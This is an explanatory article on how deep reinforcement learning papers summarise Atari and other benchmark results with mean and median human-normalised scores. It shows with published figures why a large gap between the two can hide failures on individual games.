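# Mean and median scores in deep reinforcement learning benchmarks, and what the gap between them shows

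## How a suite of games is turned into two numbers

In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring reward. Researchers often test its methods on suites of video games, especially games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A method that plays 57 games gets at least 57 scores, which papers have usually put on a common scale and reduced to a mean and a median across games. The two are often far apart. The best agent in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) had a mean of 591.9% of human performance and a median of 172.1%.

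### Agents, games and runs

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting on an environment. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) describes their interaction as a loop in which, at each time step, the environment provides an observation, the agent responds with an action, and the environment returns a reward. The agent tries to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. "Deep" refers to the many-layered neural networks that represent the policy or the estimates of future reward it is based on.

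*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned Atari games into environments of this kind by running them on an emulator of the console. The observation is the screen, the action is one of 18 combinations of joystick and button, and the reward is typically the change in the game's score since the last frame. An episode runs from the reset until the game ends or a time limit cuts it off. Bellemare and colleagues wanted a test of general competence, and the console offered hundreds of varied games that nobody had designed with AI research in mind.

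A game suite is a fixed list of such games. A method uses the same settings on every game but trains a new network for each, so the network that plays Pong was never trained on Boxing. A run is one complete training of a method on one game, and it produces one score. Researchers also loosely call a run a "seed", after the number that starts a program's random number generator. Two runs of the same method on the same game will generally end with different scores, because the network starts from random parameters and the agent explores partly at random. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that fixing the seed does not always remove the difference, because computations on graphics processors can still vary.

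The score of a run also depends on when and how the researchers measure it. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, evaluated the agent at regular intervals during training, kept the best policy they found, and averaged its score over 100 episodes. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) instead averages the last three evaluations of each run, and notes that picking the best checkpoint should give higher scores. The starting position matters too. The dueling agent with the median of 172.1% began each test episode after up to 30 idle moves. When episodes instead started from points in a human expert's game, its median fell to 115.3%, while its mean fell only from 591.9% to 567.0%.

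### Putting the scores on one scale

Raw scores from different games have no common unit. In the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues, the human player scores 9.3 in Pong and 69,571.3 in Private Eye. An average of raw scores would depend almost entirely on the few games with scores in the tens of thousands. A method could improve in Pong from −20.7, the score of random play, to 18.9, well above the human score, and add less than 40 points to the total.

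The remedy is to rescale each game between two reference points. Bellemare and colleagues gave the general form: subtract the lower reference from the score and divide by the distance between the references. On Atari the customary references are a player that presses buttons at random and a human, which gives the human-normalised score:

human-normalised score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

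On the normalised scale, random play scores 0 and the human scores 1, or 100%. In the game Asterix, random play scored 210 points and the human scored 8,503.3. The deep Q-network (DQN), the DeepMind method that set off much of this research in 2015, scored 6,011.67. The human beat random play by 8,293.3 points and DQN beat random play by 5,801.67, so DQN's normalised score is 5,801.67 divided by 8,293.3, which is 0.6996, or about 70%. Double DQN, the modified version that van Hasselt and colleagues proposed, scored 15,150, or 180% when normalised.

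The formula can give scores below 0% or above 100%. Double DQN did slightly worse than random play in Gravitar and received −0.10%. In Boxing, the human was only 4.2 points better than random play, so each point an agent wins adds about 24 percentage points, and DQN's 71.83 points became 1,708%. In Private Eye, an agent needs almost 700 points to gain one percentage point.

The human reference is a convention, so "human-level" on Atari means level with one particular set of recorded scores. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains that the reference for DQN was a professional games tester. Bellemare and colleagues had earlier recorded a beginner who had never played Atari games and who averaged 620 in Asterix. If that beginner's score had been the reference, DQN's score in Asterix would have been about 1,415% instead of 70%. Bellemare and colleagues were wary of human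 references because people often play without trying to maximise the score and bring knowledge that a program lacks. Reference values still differ between papers, and Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, say that they chose the most common ones.

### From a table of scores to a mean and a median

Suppose a method trains N times on each of M games. Following Agarwal and colleagues, write x(m,n) for the normalised score of run n on game m. The task mean is the method's average over its runs on one game:

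x̄(m) = [x(m,1) + x(m,2) + … + x(m,N)] / N

The mean score is the average of the M task means:

mean score = [x̄(1) + x̄(2) + … + x̄(M)] / M

The median score is the middle value when the M task means are sorted from lowest to highest. With 57 games, that is the 29th. With an even number of games, the median is the average of the two middle values, which are the 13th and 14th in a 26-game suite.

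When every game has the same number of runs, the order of the steps affects the median but not the mean. Averaging all M × N scores at once gives the same result as averaging the task means, but the median of all M × N scores can differ from the median of the task means. Unless a paper states otherwise, "median" on these benchmarks refers to the median of the task means.

DQN's normalised scores on its original 49 games add up to about 11,816%, and dividing by 49 gives the mean of 241.1% that van Hasselt and colleagues report. The median they report, 93.5%, is DQN's score in Fishing Derby, because it scored higher in 24 games and lower in 24. Every score contributes to the mean in proportion to its size, but the other 48 scores affect the median only by being above or below 93.5%.

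### The suites

Most of the figures in this field come from one family of Atari tests. DQN was tested on 49 games, and later work added eight to make the set of 57 known as Atari 57. In the usual test, often labelled Atari 200M, an agent trains on all or most of these games for 200 million frames each. The agent normally makes one decision every four frames, so it makes 50 million decisions per game, equivalent to about 39 days of continuous play at the console's normal speed.

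Atari 100k tests how quickly an agent learns. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 agent steps on each, which is 400,000 frames or roughly two hours of play. This is one five-hundredth of the larger budget. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022) value this research but object that such a small budget encourages researchers to focus on games where exploration is easy. Both Atari tests use human-normalised scores.

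Procgen and the DeepMind Control Suite often appear beside them. Procgen has 16 games with randomly generated levels, and researchers commonly rescale its scores between a minimum and a maximum set for each game. The DeepMind Control Suite has simulated robot tasks, such as balancing and walking. Each episode is designed to yield between 0 and 1,000 points, so researchers can normalize the scores by dividing by 1,000. Control Suite scores therefore cannot reach several hundred percent, as Atari scores routinely do.

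### How reporting both became customary

Researchers have given more than one summary since the benchmark began. Bellemare and colleagues had results for five learning agents on 55 games, which were hard to compare in a table. They proposed an average, a median and a score distribution (a curve showing the share of games on which a method reaches each score), and they printed all three. They did not trust the average alone because a single game, Zaxxon, had made one of their agents look far better than the rest. They normalised scores against those of simple scripted players or of the competing agents; human-normalised scores came later.

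"Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning", the 2015 DQN paper, led with counts of games. In the summary by Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat earlier learning methods in 43 of 49 games and passed 75% of the human tester's level in more than half of them. The second count is close to a median, since a method that exceeds 75% in more than half the games must have a median above 75%. But the headline results included neither a mean nor a median across games.

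The mean and median both appeared later the same year, when van Hasselt and colleagues normalised the scores "to obtain summary statistics across games". They printed the median above the mean in each of their tables but did not argue for either. Their paper also contains an early case in which the choice affected the ranking. Besides DQN and Double DQN, it gives figures for Gorila, a version of DQN spread over many machines, which had a much higher mean than Double DQN but a lower median. Van Hasselt and colleagues left Gorila out of their tables because its computing set-up was too different for a clear comparison.

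| Method | Games | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 49 | 241.1% | 93.5% | 2.6 |
| Gorila | 49 | 495% | 96% | 5.2 |
| Double DQN | 49 | 330.3% | 114.7% | 2.9 |
| Dueling network with prioritised replay | 57 | 591.9% | 172.1% | 3.4 |

The last row comes from *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which put the mean first and the median second, and quoted both in the text. For comparisons game by game, however, it did not use the plain human percentage. Its stated reason was that a tiny difference between two agents can become hundreds of percentage points in some games. Instead, it divided the difference between the new agent's score and the baseline's by the distance from the random-play score to the human or baseline score, whichever was higher. In Boxing, for example, Double DQN scored 81.7 against DQN's 71.83, a lead of 235 percentage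 points on the human scale but about 14% on the dueling paper's measure. The paper used this measure only for pairwise comparisons, and the mean in the table kept the human scale.

By 2017 researchers favored the median over the mean. Hessel and colleagues, whose Rainbow agent combined six improvements to DQN, opened their paper with a graph of median performance over 57 games and described tracking the median as common practice. They explained, as earlier DQN-era papers had not, that the mean is "potentially less informative" because a few games dominate it, such as Atlantis, where agents score orders of magnitude higher than humans. To see where a rise in the median came from, they also counted the games in which each agent passed 20%, 50%, 100%, 200% and 500% of human performance.

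Agarwal and colleagues observed in 2021 that papers on the smaller suite, Atari 100k, usually compared medians for the same reason: a high score in one game can inflate the mean without showing much about performance in the others. A year later, Kapturowski and colleagues called the mean and median human-normalised scores "standard metrics" for the field, but repeated the objection that both tend to ignore the games at the extremes. Their target was an agent that beat the human reference in all 57 games, and the mean and median are not enough to confirm that.

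Recent papers still train on Atari, but they rely less on reporting the mean and median together. *ANO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares training methods on 40 games with five runs each, and leads with the median and the interquartile mean (IQM), which averages only the middle half of the scores. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) uses 13 games, also with five runs each, and its headline result is a human-normalised IQM of 1.10 (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.16).

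## How the mean and the median respond to single games

In a suite of M games, a game with a normalised score of s adds s/M to the mean, whatever the agent scores in the other games. A game at human level (s = 1) adds about 1.8 percentage points to a 57-game mean. The normalisation formula sets no upper limit on s, so it doesn't limit how far one game can raise the mean. A change in one game can move the median no further than to a neighbouring score in the ranked list.

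### What one game adds to the mean

In a 55-game comparison by Agarwal and colleagues, two agents, DreamerV2 and Munchausen-IQN, had normalised scores above 50 in James Bond. That game alone added at least 50/55, or 0.91, to each agent's mean. An agent that matched the human in 50 games and random play in the other five would have a mean of 0.91. In a 26-game suite, a score of 50 in one game would add 1.92 to the mean.

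If an agent improves its James Bond score by 10%, from 50 to 55, the mean rises as much as it would if the agent had gone from random play to human level in five other games.

A full table of scores shows how uneven the contributions can be. Gruslys, Dabney and colleagues (2017), in *The Reactor*, printed raw scores in all 57 games for their own agent, Reactor, and for several earlier ones, including Rainbow. Here are some of Rainbow's results, normalised with the references in the same table:

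| Game | Human's lead over random play (points) | Rainbow's normalised score | Added to the 57-game mean (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video Pinball | 1,411.0 | 36,689% | 643.7 |
| James Bond | 273.8 | 7,224% | 126.7 |
| Demon Attack | 1,818.9 | 6,104% | 107.1 |
| Atlantis | 16,178.1 | 5,030% | 88.3 |
| Breakout | 28.8 | 1,444% | 25.3 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 22,477.8 | 231% | 4.1 |
| Pong | 35.3 | 118% | 2.1 |
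| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753.3 | 8% | 0.1 |

With these reference scores, Rainbow's mean is 1,465%, and Video Pinball accounts for 44% of it. Adding James Bond, Demon Attack, Asterix and Atlantis brings the share to 72%. The 14 games in which Rainbow scores below the human reference together add 8.6 percentage points to the mean.

Gruslys and colleagues objected that the mean gives the most weight to games that computers play well and people play badly. They named ten: Assault, Asterix, Breakout, Demon Attack, Double Dunk, Gopher, Phoenix, Star Gunner, Up'n Down and Video Pinball. By their account, these ten typically explain more than half of the variance between algorithms, so ranking methods by the mean is almost the same as ranking them on a handful of games. In their table, the ten games supply 72% of Rainbow's mean. That is a share of one agent's score, not of the variance between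 agents, but it is consistent with their claim. They could also have listed James Bond and Atlantis, where Rainbow scores above 50.

### Why some games allow such high scores

The highest normalised score a game allows depends on how many points an agent can collect and on how far the human was ahead of random play. In Pong, the first side to 21 points wins, so the raw score is always between −21 and 21. Random play scores −20.7 and the human 14.6. A perfect agent gets a normalised score of (21 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 1.18, or 118%, which adds only about 2 percentage points to a 57-game mean.

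In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human scored 30.5. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) lists a world record of 864 points, or 29.9 on the human scale. An agent that equalled the record would get about 25 times as much credit as an agent that played perfect Pong, because the human reference was much further from the best possible play in Breakout than in Pong.

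Other games have no natural end for a player who stays alive. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that agents never die in easy games such as Atlantis, so the score grows roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A 30-minute limit gives about six times the score of a five-minute limit. They argue that several leading agents had all reached the time limit in Atlantis and Video Pinball, and that only minor variations separated their scores. But these games have very large weights in the mean. A 1% change in Rainbow's Video Pinball score moves its mean by 6.6 percentage points, more than the whole contribution of Kung-Fu Master.

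Errors in such games affect the mean in the same way. The highest Atlantis score that Toromanoff and colleagues found was 2,311,815, reported in the paper on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method. They considered it almost certainly wrong because an agent could not reach it in 30 minutes. In a 57-game suite, that one score would add 249 percentage points to the mean.

A fault in the emulator subtracts a million from the score in Asterix whenever it reaches one million. An agent that plays almost perfectly can therefore finish with any score between 0 and a million, or between 0 and about 121 on the human scale, and a weaker agent can score higher. The same fault occurs in Video Pinball and Defender.

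### How the reference scores change the result

At least two sets of human reference scores are in use for Atari. The human score in Pong is 14.6 in the tables of Gruslys and colleagues and of Toromanoff and colleagues, and in the list of 26 games that Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) used for normalising in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*. It is 9.3 in the tables of van Hasselt and colleagues, which raises the normalised score of a perfect game from 1.18 to 1.39. A citation is not enough to tell which set a paper used. Lu and colleagues and Toromanoff and colleagues both attribute the 14.6 to the 2015 DQN paper, but van Hasselt and colleagues, also writing in 2015 about the same 49 games, give 9.3.

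The difference in Pong hardly affects a mean, but the difference in Boxing is large enough to matter. The human's lead over random play in Boxing is 4.2 points in one set and 12.0 in the other, and using the larger lead lowers DQN's score from 1,708% to 598%. Changing this reference alone would lower DQN's 49-game mean of 241.1% by almost 23 percentage points.

The random-play reference can matter even more, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the normalized score. For Atlantis, Gruslys and colleagues list 12,850 for random play and Toromanoff and colleagues list 22,188, while both list 29,028.1 for the human. Using the higher random score reduces the human's lead over random play from 16,178 points to 6,840 and raises Rainbow's normalized score from 50 to 118.

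Video Pinball is the most sensitive game, where random play scores 16,256.9 and the human only 17,667.9. Toromanoff and colleagues quote a mean of about 800% for Rainbow, far below the 1,465% obtained with the reference scores of Gruslys and colleagues. If random play in Video Pinball counted as 0, Rainbow's normalized score in that game would drop from 367 to 30 and its mean would be 874%. A different reference score in this game would be enough to explain most of the discrepancy. Rainbow's median would not change, because 30 is still far above it.

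Researchers had the same problem before anyone used human references on this benchmark. Bellemare and colleagues compared each of five learning agents with 37 simple scripted players, which pressed buttons at random or repeated a single action all or most of the time. In Zaxxon, the best scripted player scored 2.0 points. One of the agents used locality-sensitive hashing (LSH), which compresses the screen into a small set of features that similar screens tend to share. It scored 3,365.1, nearly 1,700 times as much, and this ratio adds about 31 to an average over 55 games. BASS, an agent that encodes the colours on the screen and their combinations, scored 2,069.1, which adds about 19.

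Zaxxon alone made LSH look far better than the other agents on average. In game-by-game statistical tests, however, LSH did better than BASS in 17 games and worse in 36. It also lost more often than it won against two of the other three agents.

One remedy they tried was to rescale the scores in each game so that the worst of the five learning agents got 0 and the best got 1. No game can then add more than 1/55 to the mean. But this scale doesn't show how good the best agent is. In Venture, BASS got a 1 for scoring 66 points, because the other four agents scored none. The human reference score for Venture in the later table of Gruslys and colleagues is 1,187.5.

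Procgen had a similar problem. Agarwal and colleagues found that papers on it reported mean PPO-normalised scores, which measure each method against PPO because most of the methods build on it. A method can reach a high multiple of PPO's score only in games where PPO did badly. Agarwal and colleagues compared six methods with ten runs per game and found that the PPO-normalised scores typically had a heavy tail, so the mean depended strongly on a small fraction of the games. They recommended the minimum-to-maximum scale instead, on which each of the 16 games adds at most 1/16 to the mean. This scale also lets researchers compare methods that aren't based on PPO.

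### Using world records as the reference

Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a stricter scale for Atari, with random play at 0 and the human world record at 1. They found records for 58 of 61 games. They argued that the usual human reference is far below the best human play, so "superhuman" is misleading on the usual scale. On the usual scale, the world records have a median of about 4,400% and a mean of about 99,300%. Video Pinball, with a record of more than 89 million points, accounts for roughly 85% of that mean.

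Measuring scores against the records changes which games contribute most to the mean. Rainbow's score in Video Pinball goes from 36,689% to about 0.6%, while its near-perfect score in Pong goes from 118% to almost 100%. Using the scores from its original paper, Rainbow has a mean of 24.10% and a median of 4.20% against the records. Both are much lower than on the human scale, but the mean is still nearly six times the median because Rainbow is close to the record in a few games and far below it in most.

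Agarwal and colleagues left record-normalised scores out of their main results because people set the records over many hours of play, whereas the standard test stops an agent after 30 minutes. A low score against the record may therefore reflect the time limit as much as the agent's ability.

Toromanoff and colleagues had anticipated this problem and removed the limit. Their test, called SABER, lets an episode run for up to 100 hours and ends it early only if the agent goes five minutes without any reward. They evaluated Rainbow and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN, under three time limits:

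| Time limit | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14.86% | 2.35% | 17.62% | 2.61% |
| 30 minutes | 17.09% | 2.61% | 20.18% | 2.81% |
| None (SABER) | 24.54% | 2.83% | 30.89% | 3.13% |

Rainbow's mean is 65% higher with no time limit than with the shortest one, and its median is 20% higher. Without a limit, however, some scores keep growing indefinitely. Rainbow-IQN was still collecting points after 100 hours in Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. Toromanoff and colleagues chose to score such games at 200% of the record, and these three scores make up a third of Rainbow-IQN's mean.

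Asteroids also accounts for about 3.4 of the 6.35 percentage points by which Rainbow-IQN leads Rainbow in the mean, because Rainbow scored below 1% of the record on that game. With longer games, the objection of Agarwal and colleagues no longer applies, but the mean again depends heavily on a few games and on an arbitrary cap.

### What it takes to move the median

Rainbow's median in the table of Gruslys and colleagues is 231%, its score in Kung-Fu Master. The next lower score is 223%, in Frostbite, and the next higher is 232%, in Fishing Derby. A change in any single game can therefore move the median only within that range. If Rainbow's score in Video Pinball fell from 36,689% to 0, the ranking would shift by one place and the median would drop to 223%. If Rainbow went from complete failure to a record score in one of its worst games, the median would rise to 232%.

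Agarwal and colleagues point out that an agent can score zero on nearly half the games without affecting its median. If Rainbow had done no better than random play in all 28 games ranked below Kung-Fu Master, its median would still be 231%. Its mean would fall only from 1,465% to 1,418%, because those 28 games contributed so little to it.

Gruslys and colleagues used Montezuma's Revenge to illustrate the problem. In this game, the agent must explore a labyrinth and rarely finds points. They noted that medians at the time were typically between 1 and 2.5, where 1 is human level. Scores of 0 and 2,500 in Montezuma's Revenge are both below human level, so they have the same effect on such a median. Progress on a hard game therefore does not change the median until the agent's score on that game passes the middle of the ranking. Rainbow would need about 11,000 points in Montezuma's Revenge to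 reach that point, more than twice the human reference score.

Reactor, the agent built by Gruslys and colleagues, scored 2,643.5 in Montezuma's Revenge, where DQN and Double DQN had scored zero. That is 56% of the way from random play to the human score, but Reactor's median of 1.87 would have been the same if it had also scored zero. The mean is hardly more responsive here, since a gain of 56 percentage points in one game adds only one percentage point to a 57-game mean. Rainbow could add as much by raising its Video Pinball score by 0.15%. Gruslys and colleagues wanted summaries that give every game the same weight, so they also reported average ranks and Elo ratings.

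### Estimating the median from five games

If the median depends on so little of the table, a researcher might be able to estimate it from fewer games and save a lot of computing time. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022) calculated in *Atari-5* that training Rainbow once on each of the 57 games takes 13,680 hours on a graphics processor, and they looked for a small set of games that could predict the 57-game median.

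They collected published results for 116 algorithms and kept the 62 that had scores in at least 40 games. They replaced each normalised score of x per cent with log₁₀(1 + x), counting negative scores as 0. This turns 231% into 2.4 and 36,689% into 4.6, so games with enormous scores no longer dominate. For every possible set of five games, they fitted a linear regression to predict an algorithm's median from its five scores, and tested it on algorithms left out of the fit.

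The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Its predictions differ from the true median by about 10% on average, so individual errors can be larger. For MuZero, a planning agent with a median of 2,041%, the prediction was 2,091%; for Agent57 it was 1,817% against a true 1,975%. Aitchison and colleagues also published smaller and larger sets, and tested the seven games of an early DQN paper for comparison:

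| Set | Number of games | Approximate average error |
|---|---|---|
| Atari-1 | 1 | 27.4% |
| Atari-3 | 3 | 13.7% |
| Atari-5 | 5 | 10.4% |
| Atari-10 | 10 | 7.2% |
| Early DQN set | 7 | 38.9% |

A single well-chosen game predicted the median better than seven games that had not been selected for this purpose. Atari-1 consists of Name This Game, where an agent's normalised score is already a rough estimate of its median. Rainbow scores 188% on this game, and its median is 231%. The best single predictor was Zaxxon, the game that had distorted the averages of Bellemare and colleagues. On a logarithmic human scale, it accounted for 90% of the variation in the medians. Pong, Tennis and Surround had almost no predictive value, probably because most algorithms easily reach the highest score these games allow.

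Five games can do this because scores in many Atari games rise and fall together from one algorithm to the next, so the 57 games provide far fewer than 57 independent pieces of evidence about a method. Scores in Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, two maze games with very similar rules, were the most strongly correlated. The Atari-5 scores also predicted the results in 17 individual games well, and ten games were enough to explain 80% of the variation in log scores across the suite.

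The predictions were poor for hard-exploration games, in which an agent seldom finds any reward by acting at random. The same five games can still predict the median, which fits the argument about Montezuma's Revenge. Most methods score below their median in the hard-exploration games, so the exact scores there don't affect the median. A researcher can therefore estimate it quite well while knowing almost nothing about how a method does in these games. Aitchison and colleagues advise anyone who cares about exploration to test those games separately.

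An average error of 10% is small compared with the differences among the 62 algorithms, which range from simple early methods to MuZero, but it matters more when two methods have similar scores. Aitchison and colleagues tested Atari-5 on a later paper that compared four methods with medians between 109% and 147%. The estimates were all too low, by 12.6% to 26.0%, so expressing each result as a fraction of Rainbow's removed most of the error. The estimates ranked the methods correctly, except that they placed C51, with a true median of 109%, above IQN, with a true median of 129%. Aitchison and colleagues therefore recommend comparing Atari-5 scores only with other Atari-5 scores.

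Researchers also use small sets of games for purposes unrelated to the median. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-level Balance between Stability and Plasticity in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on two pairs of Atari games, alternating between the games in a pair to see whether an agent could learn the second without forgetting how to play the first. Lu and colleagues studied whether an agent's learned simulation of a game is good enough to train a new agent from scratch. They began with Pong alone because errors in the motion of a single ball are easy to see. Results in Pong reveal little about the rest of the suite, so the claim that learned simulations generally fall short rests on their later tests in all 26 games of Atari 100k. When the simulation came from the world-model agent DreamerV3, the new agent did worse than the original in 23 of those games.

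## What a large gap between mean and median shows

If a method's mean score is far above its median, it must have scored far above the median in some games. The gap does not show whether the method failed in other games, because on a suite with open-ended scores such as Atari 57, going from complete failure to human level in one game raises the mean by less than two percentage points.

### Three methods on nine games

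Suppose three methods play the same nine games and get these human-normalised scores, sorted from lowest to highest:

| Method | Scores | Mean | Median | Capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2, 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 30 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 27.8 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| C | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.67 | 1.0 | 0.67 |

A and B have the same mean and median, so they would look identical in a paper that reported only those two numbers. But A learned almost nothing in four games, while B's worst score is 80% of the human reference.

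The capped mean separates them. It is the average after every score above 1 is lowered to 1 and every score below 0 is raised to 0. A's score of 30 then counts the same as its score of 1.2, and its four weak games bring the result down to 0.59. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) reported the capped mean alongside the ordinary mean in *Agent57* because it emphasizes games where an agent scores below the human reference.

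A and B have the same gap because the gap is a difference between two totals. For M games:

M × (mean − median) = total excess above the median − total shortfall below the median

In A, the four highest scores exceed the median by a total of 30.7, and the four lowest fall short of it by a total of 3.7. In B, the totals are 27.4 and 0.4. Subtracting the second total from the first gives 27 in both cases, and dividing by the nine games gives a gap of 3.0 between mean and median. A reader who knows only the gap can't recover the two totals.

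The totals also have different limits. If no score is below 0, a game can fall short of the median by at most the median (1.0 here), but it can exceed the median by any amount. A large positive gap therefore guarantees a large excess but is a poor guide to the shortfall. Raising a failing score can even widen the gap. If A's two scores of 0 rose to 1, its median would stay at 1.0 and its mean would rise to 4.22, widening the gap from 3.0 to 3.22.

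None of C's scores is above the median. Five equal it and the other four fall short by 3.0 in total, which puts the mean 0.33 below the median. Failures pull the mean down in this way on suites with a score ceiling, such as the DeepMind Control Suite, where no normalised score can exceed 1. When the median is close to the ceiling, no score can be far enough above it to offset the low ones.

This works only while the failures are a minority. If C also scored 0 in two of the games where it had scored 1, its median would drop to 0.1 and its mean to 0.44. The mean would then be above the median, even though C performed worse.

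Zhang and colleagues report a case where the mean is below the median. Besides Atari, they tested training methods on six simulated robot tasks and normalised the scores so that 1 is the level of an expert agent. One version of PAPO, a competing method, had a mean of 0.82 and a median of 1.01. The two middle scores average 1.01 and the two highest are each at least 1.01, so the two lowest can average no more than about 0.44. The mean and median therefore show that PAPO did badly on at least one task, although they don't show which.

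There is also a general limit on the gap, which can never exceed one standard deviation of the scores. Write μ for the mean, m for the median and σ for the standard deviation:

|μ − m| ≤ average of |x − m| ≤ average of |x − μ| ≤ σ

The first step holds because positive and negative differences can cancel in an average but their absolute values cannot. The next holds because no number has a smaller average distance to the scores than the median. The last holds because an average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance.

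The gap between mean and median is never larger than the standard deviation. For scores between 0 and 1, the standard deviation is at most 0.5, so the gap is too. On Atari the gap is usually far smaller than the standard deviation. The ANO method of Zhang and colleagues had a mean of 3.86, a median of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 9.23 over 40 games, so its gap was a third of its standard deviation. A gap of 3.0 requires a standard deviation of at least 3.0. The standard deviation does not help to find failures. A and B have standard deviations of 9.2 and 8.4, and nearly all of each comes from the single highest score.

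### Six agents with almost the same ratio

The nine scores of A and B are invented, but trained agents can differ in the same way. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues built Agent57 to beat the human reference in every game of Atari 57, and compared it with five other agents. R2D2 is a version of DQN with a memory, which learns from many copies of a game at once. Never Give Up (NGU) adds a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Two variants of R2D2 share parts of Agent57's design, and MuZero plans ahead with a learned model of the game. The ratios in this table are calculated from the published means and medians:

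| Agent | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median | Games above human | Capped mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent57 | 4,766% | 1,933% | 2.47 | 57 | 100.0% | 117% |
| R2D2 (bandit) | 5,462% | 2,358% | 2.32 | 54 | 96.9% | 93% |
| NGU | 3,422% | 1,360% | 2.52 | 51 | 95.1% | 64% |
| R2D2 | 4,622% | 1,936% | 2.39 | 52 | 94.3% | 50% |
| R2D2 (Retrace) | 3,518% | 1,458% | 2.41 | 52 | 94.2% | 48% |
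| MuZero | 5,662% | 2,382% | 2.38 | 51 | 89.9% | 0.03% |

The 5th percentile is the score that an agent fails to reach in about 5% of the games, so with 57 games it is close to the third-lowest score. It is 0.03% for MuZero, which is practically the level of random play, and 117% for Agent57. MuZero has the highest mean and median of the six agents, and its mean-to-median ratio of 2.38 is slightly lower than Agent57's 2.47. A reader couldn't tell from MuZero's mean, median and ratio that it learned nothing in Venture, where Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found its score on a par with random play.

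R2D2's mean and median are even closer to Agent57's. The medians are two percentage points apart and the means differ by 3%, so the two agents are as hard to tell apart by these measures as A and B. But R2D2 scores below the human reference in five games, and its 5th percentile is less than half of Agent57's.

The capped mean also shows roughly how badly an agent did in the games where it didn't beat the human reference. MuZero's capped mean is 10.1 percentage points short of 100%, a total shortfall of about 575 points over 57 games. All of that shortfall comes from the six games where MuZero wasn't above the reference, so its capped scores in those six must average about 4%. NGU was also above the reference in 51 games, but the same calculation gives an average of 53% for its other six.

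None of this could have changed the gap much. Raising MuZero's scores in its six weak games to the human level would add 10 percentage points to its mean and nothing to its median, so the gap would grow from 3,280 points to 3,290.

Agent57's training shows how little the mean and median change when an agent improves on its hardest games. The agent passed the human reference in 51 games within its first 5 billion frames, but took 78 billion to pass it in the last one, Skiing. In that game random play scores −17,098.1, the human −4,336.9 and a perfect player −3,272. Perfect play therefore gives a human-normalized score of only 108%, and going from random to perfect play in Skiing would raise a mean of 4,766% by about 0.04% of its value.

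The comparison is somewhat uneven because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues took MuZero's scores from its own paper and gave Agent57 six runs per game, compared with three for the other agents. They also counted the highest average score each agent reached during training. These choices could shift a mean, but they would hardly explain scores at the level of random play.

### A larger ratio with fewer failures

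If a large gap were a sign of failure, agents with higher ratios should fail more often. Kapturowski and colleagues published figures that go the other way. They developed MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needs far fewer frames, and compared it with other agents after short and long training. Muesli is another agent that uses a learned model. The ratios are again calculated from the means and medians:

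| Agent | Frames per game | Mean | Median | Mean ÷ median | Games above human | Capped mean | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEME | 200 million | 3,305% | 848% | 3.9 | 54 | 98% | 100% |
| MuZero | 200 million | 2,856% | 1,006% | 2.8 | 49 | 89% | 28% |
| Muesli | 200 million | 2,523% | 1,077% | 2.3 | 52 | 92% | 15% |
| MEME | 1 billion | 4,087% | 1,185% | 3.4 | 57 | 100% | 119% |
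| Agent57 | 90 billion | 4,766% | 1,933% | 2.5 | 57 | 100% | 116% |
| MuZero | 20 billion | 4,998% | 2,041% | 2.4 | 51 | 87% | 0% |

After 200 million frames, MEME has the highest ratio of mean to median of the three agents, but it also has the highest capped mean, the highest 5th percentile and the most games above the human reference. After 1 billion frames, its ratio is 3.4 and it beats the human reference in all 57 games. MuZero has a lower ratio of 2.4, but its 5th percentile is 0%.

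MuZero's long-training figures here differ from those in the Agent57 comparison, where its mean was 5,662% and its median 2,382%. This may be because Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues cite the 2019 version of the MuZero paper, while Kapturowski and colleagues cite the 2020 journal version. It is safest to compare MuZero only with agents in the same table. Both tables support the same conclusion, since MuZero is above the human reference in 51 games in each and its ratio of mean to median barely changes.

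MEME's mean after 1 billion frames is the lowest of the three agents with long training, but its ratio is high because its median is even further below the others' in proportion. MEME does better than the other two in the weaker quarter of its games, with a 25th percentile of 478% against 387% for Agent57 and 276% for MuZero, but worse around the middle. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the high ratio. Kapturowski and colleagues give 95% intervals of 3,723% to 4,445% for MEME's mean and 1,085% to 1,325% for its median, and even the lowest mean with the highest median would give a ratio of 2.8.

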